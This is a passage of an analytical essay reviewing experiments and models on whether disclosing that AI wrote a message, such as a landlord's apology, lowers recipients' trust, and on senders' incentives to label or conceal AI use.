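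Another test is whether labels change what recipients do, even when they don't change whether recipients believe the message. A tenant who learns that AI drafted her landlord's apology might phone him, spend less time on her reply, or stop reading his emails for signs of sympathy. If labels changed such choices and recipients were later glad of the change, the information would have been useful to them.

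Long and colleagues' late disclosure comes close to a third test, whether people feel wronged when they find out afterwards that AI wrote a message. Trust in the CDC fell even though its posts were accurate. To show that the origin of the text mattered, an experiment would need a comparison group who learned that the agency had concealed something more mundane, such as its use of an outside advertising firm. If trust fell equally in that group, people would be objecting to secrecy in general. A larger fall for AI would suggest that they care specifically about whether a person wrote the words.

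Experiments cannot settle whether recipients have a right to know that AI wrote a message, because a right does not depend on whether most people would use it. But they can show the drawbacks of telling people. In Long and colleagues' experiment, telling people at the start made the message slightly less credible to them and lowered their average score by about a quarter of one correct answer.

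## Whether the label changes trust in the sender

An AI label can lower a recipient's trust in the sender without making her doubt the facts in the message. For example, a tenant can still believe that the plumber will come on Thursday but think less of her landlord for letting AI write his apology. She reads the apology partly as evidence of whether he is sorry, whether he took her complaint seriously and how he is likely to handle the next leak, and the label can weaken that evidence.

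### When readers know and when they don't

The large disclosure penalty in Zhu and Molnar's email experiment also showed in how participants described Alex, the sender, before giving any ratings. Among those who believed Alex wrote the email, 11.8% of the words in these descriptions were positive and 0.8% negative. Among those told about the AI, 6.1% were positive and 3.2% negative. One of them called Alex "lazy and insincere". Another would have been hurt that a friend hadn't taken the time to write his own thanks.

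The wording of the disclosure probably explains part of the penalty. Participants read that Alex had generated the entire message and had not changed it. A landlord who corrects the date in an AI draft and adds a line about the tenant's carpet has contributed much more than Alex did, so the result is a poor guide to how much trust he would lose if his message were labeled.

When nobody mentioned AI, people gave Alex full credit for the email, even if they themselves used AI at least every other day. Molnar writes in The Conversation that these frequent users penalised disclosed AI use slightly less than people who rarely or never used it.

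Zhu and Molnar suggest some reasons for this lack of suspicion. People may think wrongly accusing a sender is worse than being fooled, and so give everyone the benefit of the doubt. They may also prefer to think well of the people they know. On average, participants estimated that 42% of Americans had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message, but that only 34% of their friends, relatives and close colleagues had. Yet nearly half of the participants had recently done so themselves.

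A sender who admits to using AI therefore competes with senders who used it without saying so and get full credit for their words. This gives senders a reason not to disclose that they used AI.

Participants who were told that the email could be either human or AI-written also rated Alex lower than those told nothing about its authorship (d = 0.51), although neither group knew who had written it. A footer such as "Messages from this office may be written with AI" could therefore lower a tenant's opinion of a landlord even if he writes every message himself.

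### Admitting AI use at work

Disclosing AI use also lowers trust outside email. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, and in all 13, participants had less trust in people or organisations that disclosed using AI than in those that did not. Those disclosing AI use included supervisors, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, and *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives some of the results. Students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

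According to a summary by Glessmer (2025), students in the grading experiment trusted the teacher less when the teacher used AI than when the teacher used a teaching assistant. Delegation alone therefore doesn't explain the lower trust. Glessmer also quotes the paper's finding that people trusted a human who disclosed AI help even less than an AI system doing the same task alone. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to confusion about the human's role. When a person and an AI share a task, an observer can't easily tell who did which part or who is responsible for the result.

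Schilke and Reimann tried gentler disclosures, including that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it, and Ober reports that trust fell in every case. A landlord who adds "I have read and checked this reply" may describe what he did more accurately to his tenant, but the sentence probably won't prevent the loss of trust.

*The transparency dilemma* also reports the same overall pattern whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. A sender who chooses to disclose might get some credit for honesty. Schilke told Ober that openness may bring such a benefit, but that the penalty for what a person reveals can outweigh it. Trust also fell when people knew about the AI use before the disclosure. People who liked technology and thought AI accurate reacted less strongly, but they still trusted the discloser less.

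Being exposed by someone else reduced trust in the sender more than any of these disclosures did. Schilke gives the example of a third party who runs the sender's work through an AI detector and announces the result. This finding is consistent with the damage from late disclosure in Long and colleagues' experiment.

### Why disclosure lowers trust

Schilke and Reimann explain the penalty through legitimacy, the perception that someone's behaviour is appropriate in its setting. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), they divide the concern into three parts. AI use may seem unusual for the task, may suggest that the person isn't committed to the job, and may make the work seem less authentic. They propose that people notice the unusualness first, almost automatically, and that this prompts them to think harder about commitment and authenticity.

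In one study, 130 Americans imagined an acquaintance in human resources telling them that she had started using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six found something socially inappropriate in what she told them. Some said that using AI this way wasn't common practice. Others thought that she was "taking the easy route", or that relying on AI in such a human process could seem insincere.

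The answers show how people describe their objections, but they are weaker evidence that people come up with these three concerns unprompted. Schilke and Reimann asked about each concern in turn and defined the moral one partly as whether the person's actions were "sincere", so it's not surprising that many answers mentioned sincerity. The 54 people who had no objection did not answer these questions.

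A later experiment confirmed that disclosure lowered all three perceptions as well as trust. The researchers controlled who saw a disclosure but not whether participants found AI use normal, so the proposed order of the reactions depends more on theory. If that order is right, disclosure should reduce trust less when using AI for a task becomes ordinary.

### Wanting disclosure and penalising it

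Sahebi and colleagues asked their 547 participants how important it was, in general, to disclose the use of AI to help write text. The average answer was 5.40 on a seven-point scale, well above the neutral 4. They also asked how participants would view a text if they saw such a disclosure. The average answer was 4.17, just above neutral, so on average participants did not expect to think less of a text because of the disclosure.

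Participants read a message in favour of remote work from JT, the sender in the experiment, and rated how dependable, honest, reliable, sincere and trustworthy he seemed. They trusted him less if AI had helped with a social media post, and much less if AI had written the whole message. Sahebi and colleagues call this the disclosure paradox. People want to know about AI use and believe that knowing won't sway them, but they then penalise the sender who tells them.

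The paradox is clearer for some messages than for others. The general question was about AI that *helps* someone write, and the participants' prediction was about right for work emails but wrong for social media posts. For emails written with AI help, a rough calculation from the published averages shows that the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.4 points of trust to a gain of about 0.1. The penalty was largest for messages that AI had written without any help or oversight from the sender, but nobody asked participants to predict their reaction to those. They also predicted how they would view the *text*, whereas the trust ratings were about the sender. Sahebi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the paradox by comparing general opinions with reactions to particular messages and did not test it directly.

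They suggest that people read a social media post as personal expression but a work email as a tool for getting things done. A landlord's email to a tenant can be both. The tenant may not mind if AI helped write the part about when the plumber is coming, but the apology in the same email is closer to personal expression.

Some senders avoided the penalty because participants did not take in the disclosure. Of the participants who misidentified the author of an AI-assisted message, 92% thought a human had written it, even though the researchers had just told them otherwise. The main analysis excluded these participants, but including them did not change the findings.

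### How much of the message AI wrote

A label that reads "Drafted with AI assistance" could describe one polished sentence or a whole email. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how much the amount matters. The researchers asked 261 people in Japan to read texts of about 20 sentences and rate the author. They then told participants that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted the supposed AI sentences, and asked for the ratings again. AI had actually written every text, so the quality of the writing could not vary with the stated percentage.

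The higher the percentage, the more the author's ratings fell for trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. Competence ratings fell least, a little over half as steeply as trustworthiness ratings on the same scale.

The effect also depended on the purpose of the text. The 18 texts included letters to friends, political speeches, encyclopaedia entries and passages from novels. AI use lowered ratings of the writer's trustworthiness, caring and likability more for letters of thanks or encouragement than for factual descriptions, but it lowered ratings of competence less. Readers seem to have doubted that a person who uses AI for a thank-you letter is grateful, while still accepting that he is capable.

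In their comments, participants distinguished between AI that helped the sender and AI that replaced the sender's own work. The most common kind of comment, 183 out of 929, treated the AI as an appropriate assistant, and about two thirds of these came from people who had seen an AI share below 50%. Another 103 complained of a lack of effort or independence, and three quarters of these came from people who had seen a share of 50% or more. Some messages drew objections even when the share was small. One participant who saw an apology letter with a 10% share wrote that AI use, "even just a little", made its sincerity doubtful.

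Nakano and colleagues found that people with more experience and understanding of AI reacted less severely, but that this mattered less than the purpose of the writing. Their design may exaggerate all the changes, because asking people to rate the same author again right after a disclosure strongly hints that the disclosure should matter. The study is more useful for comparing percentages and kinds of writing than for estimating how much a real label would reduce trust. Few real labels would give a percentage, and a percentage of sentences doesn't show whether AI wrote the apology itself or the greeting.

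### A line at the end of a work email

Karabelnicoff and Madsen's *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (2025 proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society) reports the experiment closest to a label in an email signature. They analysed answers from 232 full-time office workers in the UK, US and Canada. Each participant read four email exchanges in which one employee of an imaginary marketing agency asked another for advice. Half the participants saw replies that ended with "(Edited by ChatGPT)". People had written all the emails, so only the label differed between the two groups.

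Before and after reading the exchange, participants estimated, from 0 to 100, the chance that the first employee would follow the advice. Karabelnicoff and Madsen also varied whether the adviser was reliable and whether the argument was strong.

| Difference between the emails | Extra gain in the estimated chance |
|---|---|
| No AI label instead of "(Edited by ChatGPT)" | 7 points |
| Strong argument instead of a weak one | 19 points |
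| Reliable adviser instead of an unreliable one | 21 points |

The label's effect was statistically clear, though the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 3 to 11 points. The reduction was fairly constant across emails, and participants gave reliable advisers and strong arguments about as much extra weight with the label as without it.

The participants predicted what a fictional colleague would do, which is not quite the same as trusting the adviser themselves. The comparison is still useful for the landlord's case, because most experiments on the disclosure penalty use strangers, about whom readers know only one message and one label. A tenant whose landlord has fixed every previous leak within two days already knows much more about him than she could learn from the label. A landlord who has ignored his tenant's last three emails won't restore her trust by removing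 it.

### Patients who preferred the AI's drafts

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller penalty in a survey of patients at Duke University Health System, reported in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence-Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. The 1,455 respondents, members of Duke's patient advisory committee, rated replies to patients' messages in late 2023. The researchers varied whether AI or a human had drafted the reply, how serious the topic was, and whether a notice named AI, a human or nobody as the author.

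Patients slightly preferred the AI drafts. On a five-point scale, they rated them 0.30 points higher than the human drafts for satisfaction, 0.28 points higher for usefulness and 0.43 points higher for feeling cared for. When a notice named AI as the author, satisfaction was 0.13 points lower than when it named a human, and 0.09 points lower than when there was no notice. More than 75% of patients were satisfied regardless of the author or the notice.

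If the two effects simply add together, a labelled AI draft would still satisfy patients about 0.2 points more than an unlabelled human one:

0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21

A clinic could therefore adopt AI drafts, tell every patient about them and still have slightly more satisfied patients. Cavalier and colleagues conclude that clinics should keep disclosing AI use out of respect for patients' autonomy, despite the small loss in satisfaction. Their respondents were volunteers on an advisory committee and were more educated than the members who didn't respond, so other patients might react differently. Respondents also rated their satisfaction with a reply, not their trust in the doctor, and a patient could be happy with a clear explanation of her blood test but still wonder whether her doctor had looked at the result.

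Dividing each loss by the full range of its scale gives a rough comparison of the penalties across settings. In every row, the loss is relative to people who were told that a human wrote the message.

| Message and AI's part in it | What readers rated | Loss, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a patient, notice naming AI as author (Cavalier and colleagues) | Satisfaction with the reply | 3% |
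| Work email, AI helped (Sahebi and colleagues) | Trust in the sender | 2.5%, not significant |
| Social media post, AI helped (Sahebi and colleagues) | Trust in the sender | 13% |
| Work email, AI alone (Sahebi and colleagues) | Trust in the sender | 24% |
| Social media post, AI alone (Sahebi and colleagues) | Trust in the sender | 24% |

The disclosure penalty varies too much to be treated as one number. Readers penalised AI use little when they mainly wanted information or when the sender had done part of the writing, and heavily when the sender had left everything to the software. The patient survey doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because its notice named AI as the author and the penalty was still small. Patients may care more about getting a clear answer than about who worded it.

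### Bias or a sound inference

Trusting a sender less because of an AI label can be reasonable rather than prejudiced. If careless people use AI more than careful people do, the label is evidence of carelessness, and a sensible reader should take it into account. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much the label should lower the reader's trust.

Suppose that half of all landlords care about their tenants' complaints. Of those who care, 30% use AI to write their replies. Of those who don't, 60% do. Every landlord who uses AI labels the email. Out of 1,000 landlords, 150 who care and 300 who don't will send a labelled reply, so

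P(cares | label) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.15 / 0.45 = 1/3

The label lowers the chance that the landlord cares from 1/2 to 1/3. The tenant can reach this conclusion without disliking machines, and she would be mistaken to ignore the label.

Now suppose that landlords who care use AI just as often as the others, at 60%. Then

P(cares | label) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1/2

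She would be wrong to conclude from his use of AI that he is probably careless, because the chance of that is the same as before she saw the label.

Whether the penalty is fair therefore depends partly on who uses AI, and none of these experiments measured whether careless senders use it more. Zhu and Molnar came closest by recording which participants used chatbots to write messages. Use was slightly more common among younger, better-educated and higher-earning people. These differences are weak evidence of whether someone is considerate, but they don't fit the idea that AI is mainly a tool for lazy people.

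### Losing credit for the words

A tenant can reasonably think less of a landlord after seeing a label, even if caring and careless landlords use AI equally. Zhu and Molnar explain this with signalling theory, which holds that a signal is believable when it takes effort or sacrifice to send or is hard to fake. A thoughtful apology counts in a landlord's favour because a landlord who didn't care would be less likely to take the trouble to write one.

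To put invented numbers on this, suppose that 80% of caring landlords would write a warm apology unaided, but only 20% of the others would. A tenant who reads a warm apology and believes that her landlord wrote it should conclude that

P(cares | warm apology, own words) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If AI writes an equally warm apology for anyone who asks, and people who care use it as often as people who don't, the warmth is no longer evidence that the sender cares. A label would lower her estimate of the chance that he cares from 80% back to 50%, because it removes her reason for thinking he cares without giving her evidence that he doesn't.

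Cavalier and colleagues found that patients felt more cared for when they read AI drafts than human ones, which makes the assumption about AI's warmth plausible. The wording of an AI draft may reveal very little about how much the doctor who sent it cares.

This loss of credit could explain much of the gap between Zhu and Molnar's "human" and "AI" groups. Testing that would require knowing what people thought of Alex before they read the email. If the label only returned their opinion to that starting point, they were withdrawing credit that Alex hadn't earned. If it pushed their opinion lower, they were treating AI use as a bad sign in itself. Zhu and Molnar did not collect this earlier rating, though words like "lazy" suggest that some people did more than withdraw credit.

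Other results are mixed on whether the loss of trust is reasonable or biased. Readers penalised AI use most in letters to friends, where the words matter most as evidence of feeling, and penalised it more as AI's share of the text grew. Both responses are reasonable. But trust also fell in Schilke and Reimann's experiments when AI had only proofread the work, which is little evidence that the sender doesn't care. That looks more like bias, unless some participants didn't believe that AI had only proofread.

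Judging senders by their use of AI can also be accurate on average but unfair to an individual. Sahebi and colleagues point out that the penalty may fall on people who use AI to help them write in a second language. In this group, both caring and careless senders have a good reason to use AI, so its use reveals little about how much they care. Nakano and colleagues suggest that senders might reduce the penalty by explaining why they used AI. A tenant who reads "I used AI to help with my English" can better judge her landlord than one who reads only "Drafted with AI assistance".

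### What changes as AI use spreads

If almost everyone uses AI to write emails, a recipient can't learn much about any one sender from a label. The same calculation shows this, again assuming that half of all landlords care and that everyone is honest about using AI. It also shows what the tenant should conclude when a landlord truthfully says they didn't use AI.

| Caring landlords who use AI | Other landlords who use AI | Chance he cares, given an AI label | Chance he cares, given a truthful "no AI" |
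|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 33% | 64% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 47% | 67% |
| 30% | 90% | 25% | 88% |

When 80% of caring landlords use AI, the label can never justify putting the chance that a landlord cares below 44%, because at most 100% of the others can use it. The penalty for carelessness should then nearly disappear. But if AI use spread mainly among careless landlords, as in the last row, the label would become a worse sign than it is now. The effect of a rise in overall use therefore depends on who the new users are.

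As the AI label becomes a weaker signal, writing without AI can become a stronger one. Some participants in Nakano and colleagues' study already praised an author's sincerity or intelligence when they learned that AI had written 0% of the text. The researchers compare this with the premium people pay for handmade goods. A landlord who wants the same praise can falsely claim to have written a message without AI, and the tenant would have no way to check.

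Senders should also get less credit for warm words, whether or not they use labels. A tenant who knows that most landlords use AI should no longer treat an unlabelled apology as strong evidence of remorse. Zhu and Molnar's participants had not made this adjustment by November 2024.

The trust penalty may not fade as AI use becomes more common. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether wider use will make disclosure less suspect. Their theory gives some reason to expect this, since AI use would stop seeming unusual. But in both their experiments and Zhu and Molnar's, people who often used AI still penalised others for using it, so familiarity has not been enough to remove the penalty so far. For example, a tenant who uses AI in her own work may still want her landlord to apologise in his own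 words.

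## What senders do when labelling is their choice

The law leaves the labelling of most AI-written correspondence to the sender, so the landlord can usually decide whether his tenant sees a label. An argument in economics suggests that she could learn the truth anyway. Senders with good news about themselves will reveal it, so receivers can infer that those who stay silent have bad news. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), developed the argument for sellers who know more about their products than buyers do.

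### Why silence should give senders away

Imagine five landlords who each send a tenant an apology. They wrote 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of their apologies themselves, and AI wrote the rest. Each tenant gives her landlord a score equal to the percentage she thinks he wrote. If no landlord says how much he wrote, each tenant knows only that hers is one of the five, so she gives him the average score, 50.

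The landlord who wrote everything is better off saying so, because his score rises from 50 to 100. Tenants can then work out that a silent landlord is one of the other four, whose average is 37.5. This gives the next landlord a reason to speak, and the process repeats:

| Landlords still silent | Score for silence | Who gains most by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 75%, 50%, 25%, 0% | 50 | The one who wrote 100% |
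| 75%, 50%, 25%, 0% | 37.5 | The one who wrote 75% |
| 50%, 25%, 0% | 25 | The one who wrote 50% |
| 25%, 0% | 12.5 | The one who wrote 25% |
| 0% | 0 | Nobody |

The last landlord gains nothing by staying silent, because his tenant can now infer that AI wrote the whole apology. All the tenants therefore end up informed without a law requiring labels.

This works only if tenants can verify what a landlord tells them, or at least know that he can't lie. Otherwise all five landlords would claim to have written every word.

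Disclosing must also take nothing away from the sender. If it takes away the equivalent of 15 points, the landlord who wrote 25% would end up with 10 points by disclosing and 12.5 by staying silent. He stays silent, and tenants can't tell him from the landlord who wrote nothing.

Finally, recipients must take silence as a sign that the sender used AI. If tenants assume that a silent landlord wrote everything himself, they already give him a score of 100, and no landlord gains by disclosing. Zhu and Molnar's participants came close to assuming this when they gave full credit to a sender who said nothing about AI.

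### Proving that a person wrote the message

Because of the disclosure penalty, admitting to AI use usually counts against the sender. The favourable claim is "I wrote this myself", so unravelling has to start with senders who can make that claim credibly. A tenant has reason to believe a landlord who admits that AI wrote his apology, since the landlord would gain little by making that up. The tenant has less reason to believe a landlord who says he wrote it himself, because he would say the same if AI had written it.

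Recipients can't reliably tell by reading closely whether AI wrote an unlabelled message. In six experiments with 4,600 participants, Jakesch (2022) found that people could not detect AI-written self-presentations in professional, hospitality and dating settings. They relied on intuitive but flawed rules, such as associating contractions, first-person pronouns and family topics with human writers. Because these rules are predictable, AI can produce text that readers find "more human than human". For example, a landlord who wanted to disguise an AI-written apology could ask for a few contractions and a mention of his daughter.

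Software doesn't help much either, since the absence of a watermark proves little about whether a person wrote the message. Photos and videos are easier to authenticate. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* notes that YouTube shows a "Captured with a camera" notice when a video's signed metadata confirms it. Text has no equivalent, since even a recording of the landlord typing every word would not rule out that he was copying from a chatbot on his phone.

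Mitrevska and colleagues argue for labelling human-made content as well as AI content, based on their experiment with faces. But they also point out that viewers have little basis for rejecting a wrong label when the content offers no reliable clue to its origin. A "written by a person" label on an email would therefore be useful only if someone other than the sender could vouch for it.

Altay and Gilardi found that readers of labelled text tend to assume AI did everything, which is a further problem for the landlords in the middle of the table. If the landlord who wrote 75% of his apology adds "Drafted with AI assistance", his tenant may credit him with much less than that, and he could do better by leaving the label off.

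Creators describe the same worry in interviews for *Unspectacular Feed*. One, who made finance content for Instagram, had used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout. This person considered the edits minor and had not disclosed them, and feared that a label would make viewers assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. A media artist recalled the backlash against another artist who had used AI only to adjust the colours of an animation. Fuller disclosure could prevent such misunderstandings, but the media artist did not want to publish prompts because they considered them creative work.

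### How recipients interpret silence

Economists have tested the unravelling argument under conditions that should favour it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or send nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and senders earned more when the guesses were high. Disclosure was free and receivers could trust it, so only the premise about silence was in doubt.

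Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, so unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about senders who revealed nothing. Senders seem to have understood this, because how much they withheld depended closely on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers didn't get repeated feedback. With feedback, a receiver can learn that a silent sender usually had a low number. A tenant almost never finds out afterwards that AI wrote an unlabelled email, so she may learn no more about what a missing label means from a hundred emails than from one. She also faces a harder problem than those receivers, because a landlord who wrote his own email can't prove it.

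An earlier study of Airbnb hosts suggests when people do become suspicious. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to imagine choosing a host and to rate the trustworthiness of ten real profiles, all written by people, from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the researchers led half of the participants to believe that AI had written the profiles. They labelled each profile and showed a short demonstration video in which an AI system appeared to write one from a host's Facebook page. Among the 389 participants in the analysis, the average rating was 66.6 in both groups.

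In two further experiments, the researchers told participants that AI had written some of the profiles and hosts had written the others. Participants then trusted a host less if the profile was labelled as AI-written or if they suspected AI had written it. People distrusted AI-written profiles when they thought they were seeing a mixture, but not when they thought AI had written them all. The researchers named this the Replicant Effect.

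Email is now such a mixture, and so is the rental business. According to TechSpot's *Your Airbnb host might actually be AI*, several companies sell AI tools that handle guests' messages, and one of them, Hostaway, has claimed that over 70% of vacation rental managers have integrated AI in some form. If recipients learned this, they might start to doubt unlabelled messages, as the unravelling argument requires.

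But their suspicion could fall on the wrong people. Participants in the Airbnb study tended to suspect the same profiles of being AI-written, although none were. They were probably responding to a shared idea of what AI text looks like. In the unravelling argument, a tenant doubts every silent landlord equally, which gives the honest ones a reason to speak. If she instead doubts those whose prose is stiff, she will distrust a landlord who writes awkwardly himself and trust one who uses a fluent AI tool.

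### When silence looks like good news

Labelling some messages can also make unlabelled ones seem more trustworthy. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) identified this effect in research on fact-checking. In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false news headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers".

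On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. But when some headlines carried a warning, the average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without one, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. These increases were about a third as large as the warning's effect. Of the participants asked what a missing warning meant, 21.5% said fact-checkers had verified the headline.

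The second experiment used a much clearer warning, the word "FALSE" stamped across the picture, and 1,568 people said whether they would share each headline. They were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines when no headlines were stamped. When three quarters of the false headlines were stamped, they were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped ones but 36.2% of the unstamped false ones.

Believing the unstamped headlines more was reasonable on average, because 16 of the 20 that each participant in that group saw were true, compared with half of all the headlines. It was a mistake only for the four false headlines that had not been stamped. Pennycook and colleagues show with a mathematical model that a perfectly rational reader would also believe an unstamped headline more, whatever she thought of it beforehand.

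The same reasoning applies to AI labels if readers think of AI writing as bad news. Suppose that AI drafts half of all landlords' emails, and that nobody labels an email they wrote themselves. The more AI drafts carry a label, the safer it is to assume that a person wrote the others:

| Share of AI drafts with a label | Chance that AI drafted an unlabelled email |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 44% |
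| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |

For example, if half of 1,000 emails are AI drafts and 80% of those drafts are labelled, the unlabelled emails consist of 100 AI drafts and 500 human emails, so 17% of them are AI-written. Landlords who label their drafts therefore make it easier for the others to pass off AI writing as their own. Silence looks better as more senders label because the label is bad news, whereas in the unravelling argument people disclose good news, which makes silence look worse.

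Pennycook and colleagues also found that the implied truth effect disappeared, and even reversed slightly, when they stamped three quarters of the true headlines "TRUE" as well. Participants could then tell that a headline without a stamp was unchecked. The equivalent for email would be a reliable "written by a person" label, but nobody can verify that a person wrote a message.

### What happens when some labels are missing

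*That's another doom I haven't thought about* directly tested missing labels, using images. Participants from the US and the EU judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half of the claims were true, and an AI-generated image accompanied half of the true claims and half of the false ones. One group saw no labels, and a second saw a label on every AI image. For the last group, a third of the posts were labelled wrongly, with some AI images left unlabelled and some human-made images labelled "AI-Generated".

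The labels gave little protection. People correctly rejected a false claim with an AI image 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. Their overall ability to tell true claims from false ones was slightly worse with labels (0.41, where 0 means no ability) than without (0.47). The researchers conclude that people used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim instead of thinking harder about whether it was true.

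People in the group where a third of the labels were wrong still relied on them. They were more likely to believe false claims with AI images than people in the group with correct labels, because some of those images had no label. They were also poor at noticing the errors. When asked, 72% said that some AI images had lacked a label, but so did 67.3% of the group in which every AI image had one. The question may have led people to say yes, but the small gap suggests that most were guessing.

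Their opinions were much stricter than their behaviour. Most expected users to lose trust in a labelling system after learning of such errors, even rare ones. Yet 75.7% of those who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms.

Participants were told that the platform's own system applied the labels. A tenant who knows that her landlord can delete a label has more reason to be wary of an unlabelled email. But this can make her warier only if it occurs to her, and a deleted label leaves nothing on the screen to remind her.

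### When hiding AI use pays

Even if readers are trusting, a sender who hides AI use risks being caught. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, weigh that risk in a mathematical model of creators on a platform such as YouTube. The platform requires creators to disclose AI use but can't detect it perfectly. A creator can work without AI, use AI and say so, or use AI and hide it.

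If readers don't know about the AI, the content has its full value, v. If the creator discloses, readers discount it and it keeps only a fraction f. If the creator hides the AI use and the platform detects it, readers apply that discount and a second one for the concealment, so the content keeps f × k. Write β for the chance of detection. Leaving aside any penalty from the platform, the two options are worth

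disclose: f × v

hide: β × f × k × v + (1 − β) × v

The platform's commission and the creator's costs are the same in both cases, so they don't affect the choice. Hiding pays when the second line is larger than the first. Dividing both by v gives

βfk + 1 − β > f

Moving the terms that contain β to one side gives

1 − f > β(1 − fk)

and so hiding pays when

β < (1 − f) / (1 − fk)

Suppose that a label costs a message 30% of its value (f = 0.7) and that getting caught halves what is left (k = 0.5). The threshold is

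(1 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.3 / 0.65 = 0.46

A sender who cares only about this value does better to hide his AI use if the chance of detection is below about 46%. At a 40% chance, hiding is worth 0.74 on average and disclosing 0.70. At 50%, hiding is worth only 0.675.

The threshold depends heavily on how much readers mind the label:

| Value kept with a label (f) | Mild reaction to concealment (k = 0.8) | Moderate (k = 0.5) | Severe (k = 0.2) |
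|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36% | 18% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 68% | 46% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 67% | 56% |

If a label lowers a message's value by a tenth, disclosing AI use is the better choice even when the risk of detection is modest. If it lowers the value by half, disclosing is better only when detection is more likely than not. Hiding AI use is therefore most attractive for messages where readers care most about who wrote them, such as apologies and thank-you letters. In the model, some creators avoid AI where readers dislike it most, those whose readers dislike it moderately may hide it, and those whose readers hardly mind disclose it.

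### How far the model fits an email

Wu and colleagues assume that detection works more than half the time, so the 46% in the example lies below the range they study. Within that range, a creator with f = 0.7 and k = 0.5 would always disclose. A landlord's email is well outside it. His tenant has no access to a watermark detector and no platform checks the message for her, so his risk might be closer to 5%. Hiding would then be worth

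0.05 × 0.35 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.97

compared with 0.70 for disclosing. A penalty could change his mind, but at that rate of detection it would have to exceed five times the full value of the message.

The model also assumes that AI content keeps its full value if nobody detects it. This is realistic for now, because readers of ordinary emails rarely suspect AI. If they became suspicious of silence, an unlabelled message would keep only some fraction s of its value, and the threshold would become

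(s − f) / (s − fk)

With f = 0.7 and k = 0.5 as before, a 10% discount for silence (s = 0.9) lowers the threshold from 46% to 36%. If silence became as damaging as the label itself (s = 0.7), the threshold would fall to zero and nobody would gain by hiding, which is the unravelling result. When detection is weak, the incentive to label therefore depends heavily on how suspicious recipients are of silence.

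In the model, a wrong accusation does no lasting harm because a creator who worked without AI can appeal at no cost and always wins. A landlord whose tenant wrongly suspects him of using AI has no such appeal. The model also assumes that each creator publishes only once, so it leaves out the damage exposure could do to an ongoing relationship.

In the model, the penalty that earns the platform most falls from high to moderate and eventually to zero as AI content becomes more valuable, which is discouraging for anyone who relies on platforms to enforce disclosure. In the paper's example, detection works 60% of the time and k is 0.8. Once AI is good enough that every creator uses it, the platform imposes no penalty and about 77% of creators hide their use. The disclosure rule still helps a little without a penalty, because readers would see an AI label on about 69% of the content, compared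 with 60% if the platform relied on detection alone.

### What senders do in practice

Nobody seems to have measured how often people label AI-written emails, because a researcher who finds an unlabelled email usually can't tell whether AI wrote it. Online advertising is a useful comparison because influencers also decide post by post whether to tell readers something that may lower their opinion, but outsiders can often find out whether an unlabelled post is an advertisement.

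In a sweep published in 2024, the European Commission and national consumer authorities checked 576 influencers. Of these, 97% posted commercial content, but only 20% systematically disclosed that it was advertising, even though EU consumer law requires them to. The platforms offer their own labels, such as Instagram's "paid partnership" switch, but 38% did not use them.

*Endorsements on Social Media* (Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty, 2018) reports a similar pattern. The study searched about 500,000 YouTube videos and 2.1 million Pinterest posts for affiliate links, which pay the poster when a viewer buys something. Only about a tenth of the content with such links had any disclosure. Affiliate links can be identified from their web addresses even when the creator doesn't mention them. AI text has no comparable marker, so a sender who hides its use runs a smaller risk of being found out than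 these creators did.

Surveys suggest that concealing AI use is common among workers too. In a 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57% of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented AI-generated work as their own. In Slack's Workforce Index from late 2024, 48% of desk workers said they would be uncomfortable telling their manager they had used AI for common tasks. Their main reasons were that using AI felt like cheating and that they might seem lazy or less competent. Zhu and Molnar's participants judged Alex in much the same way.

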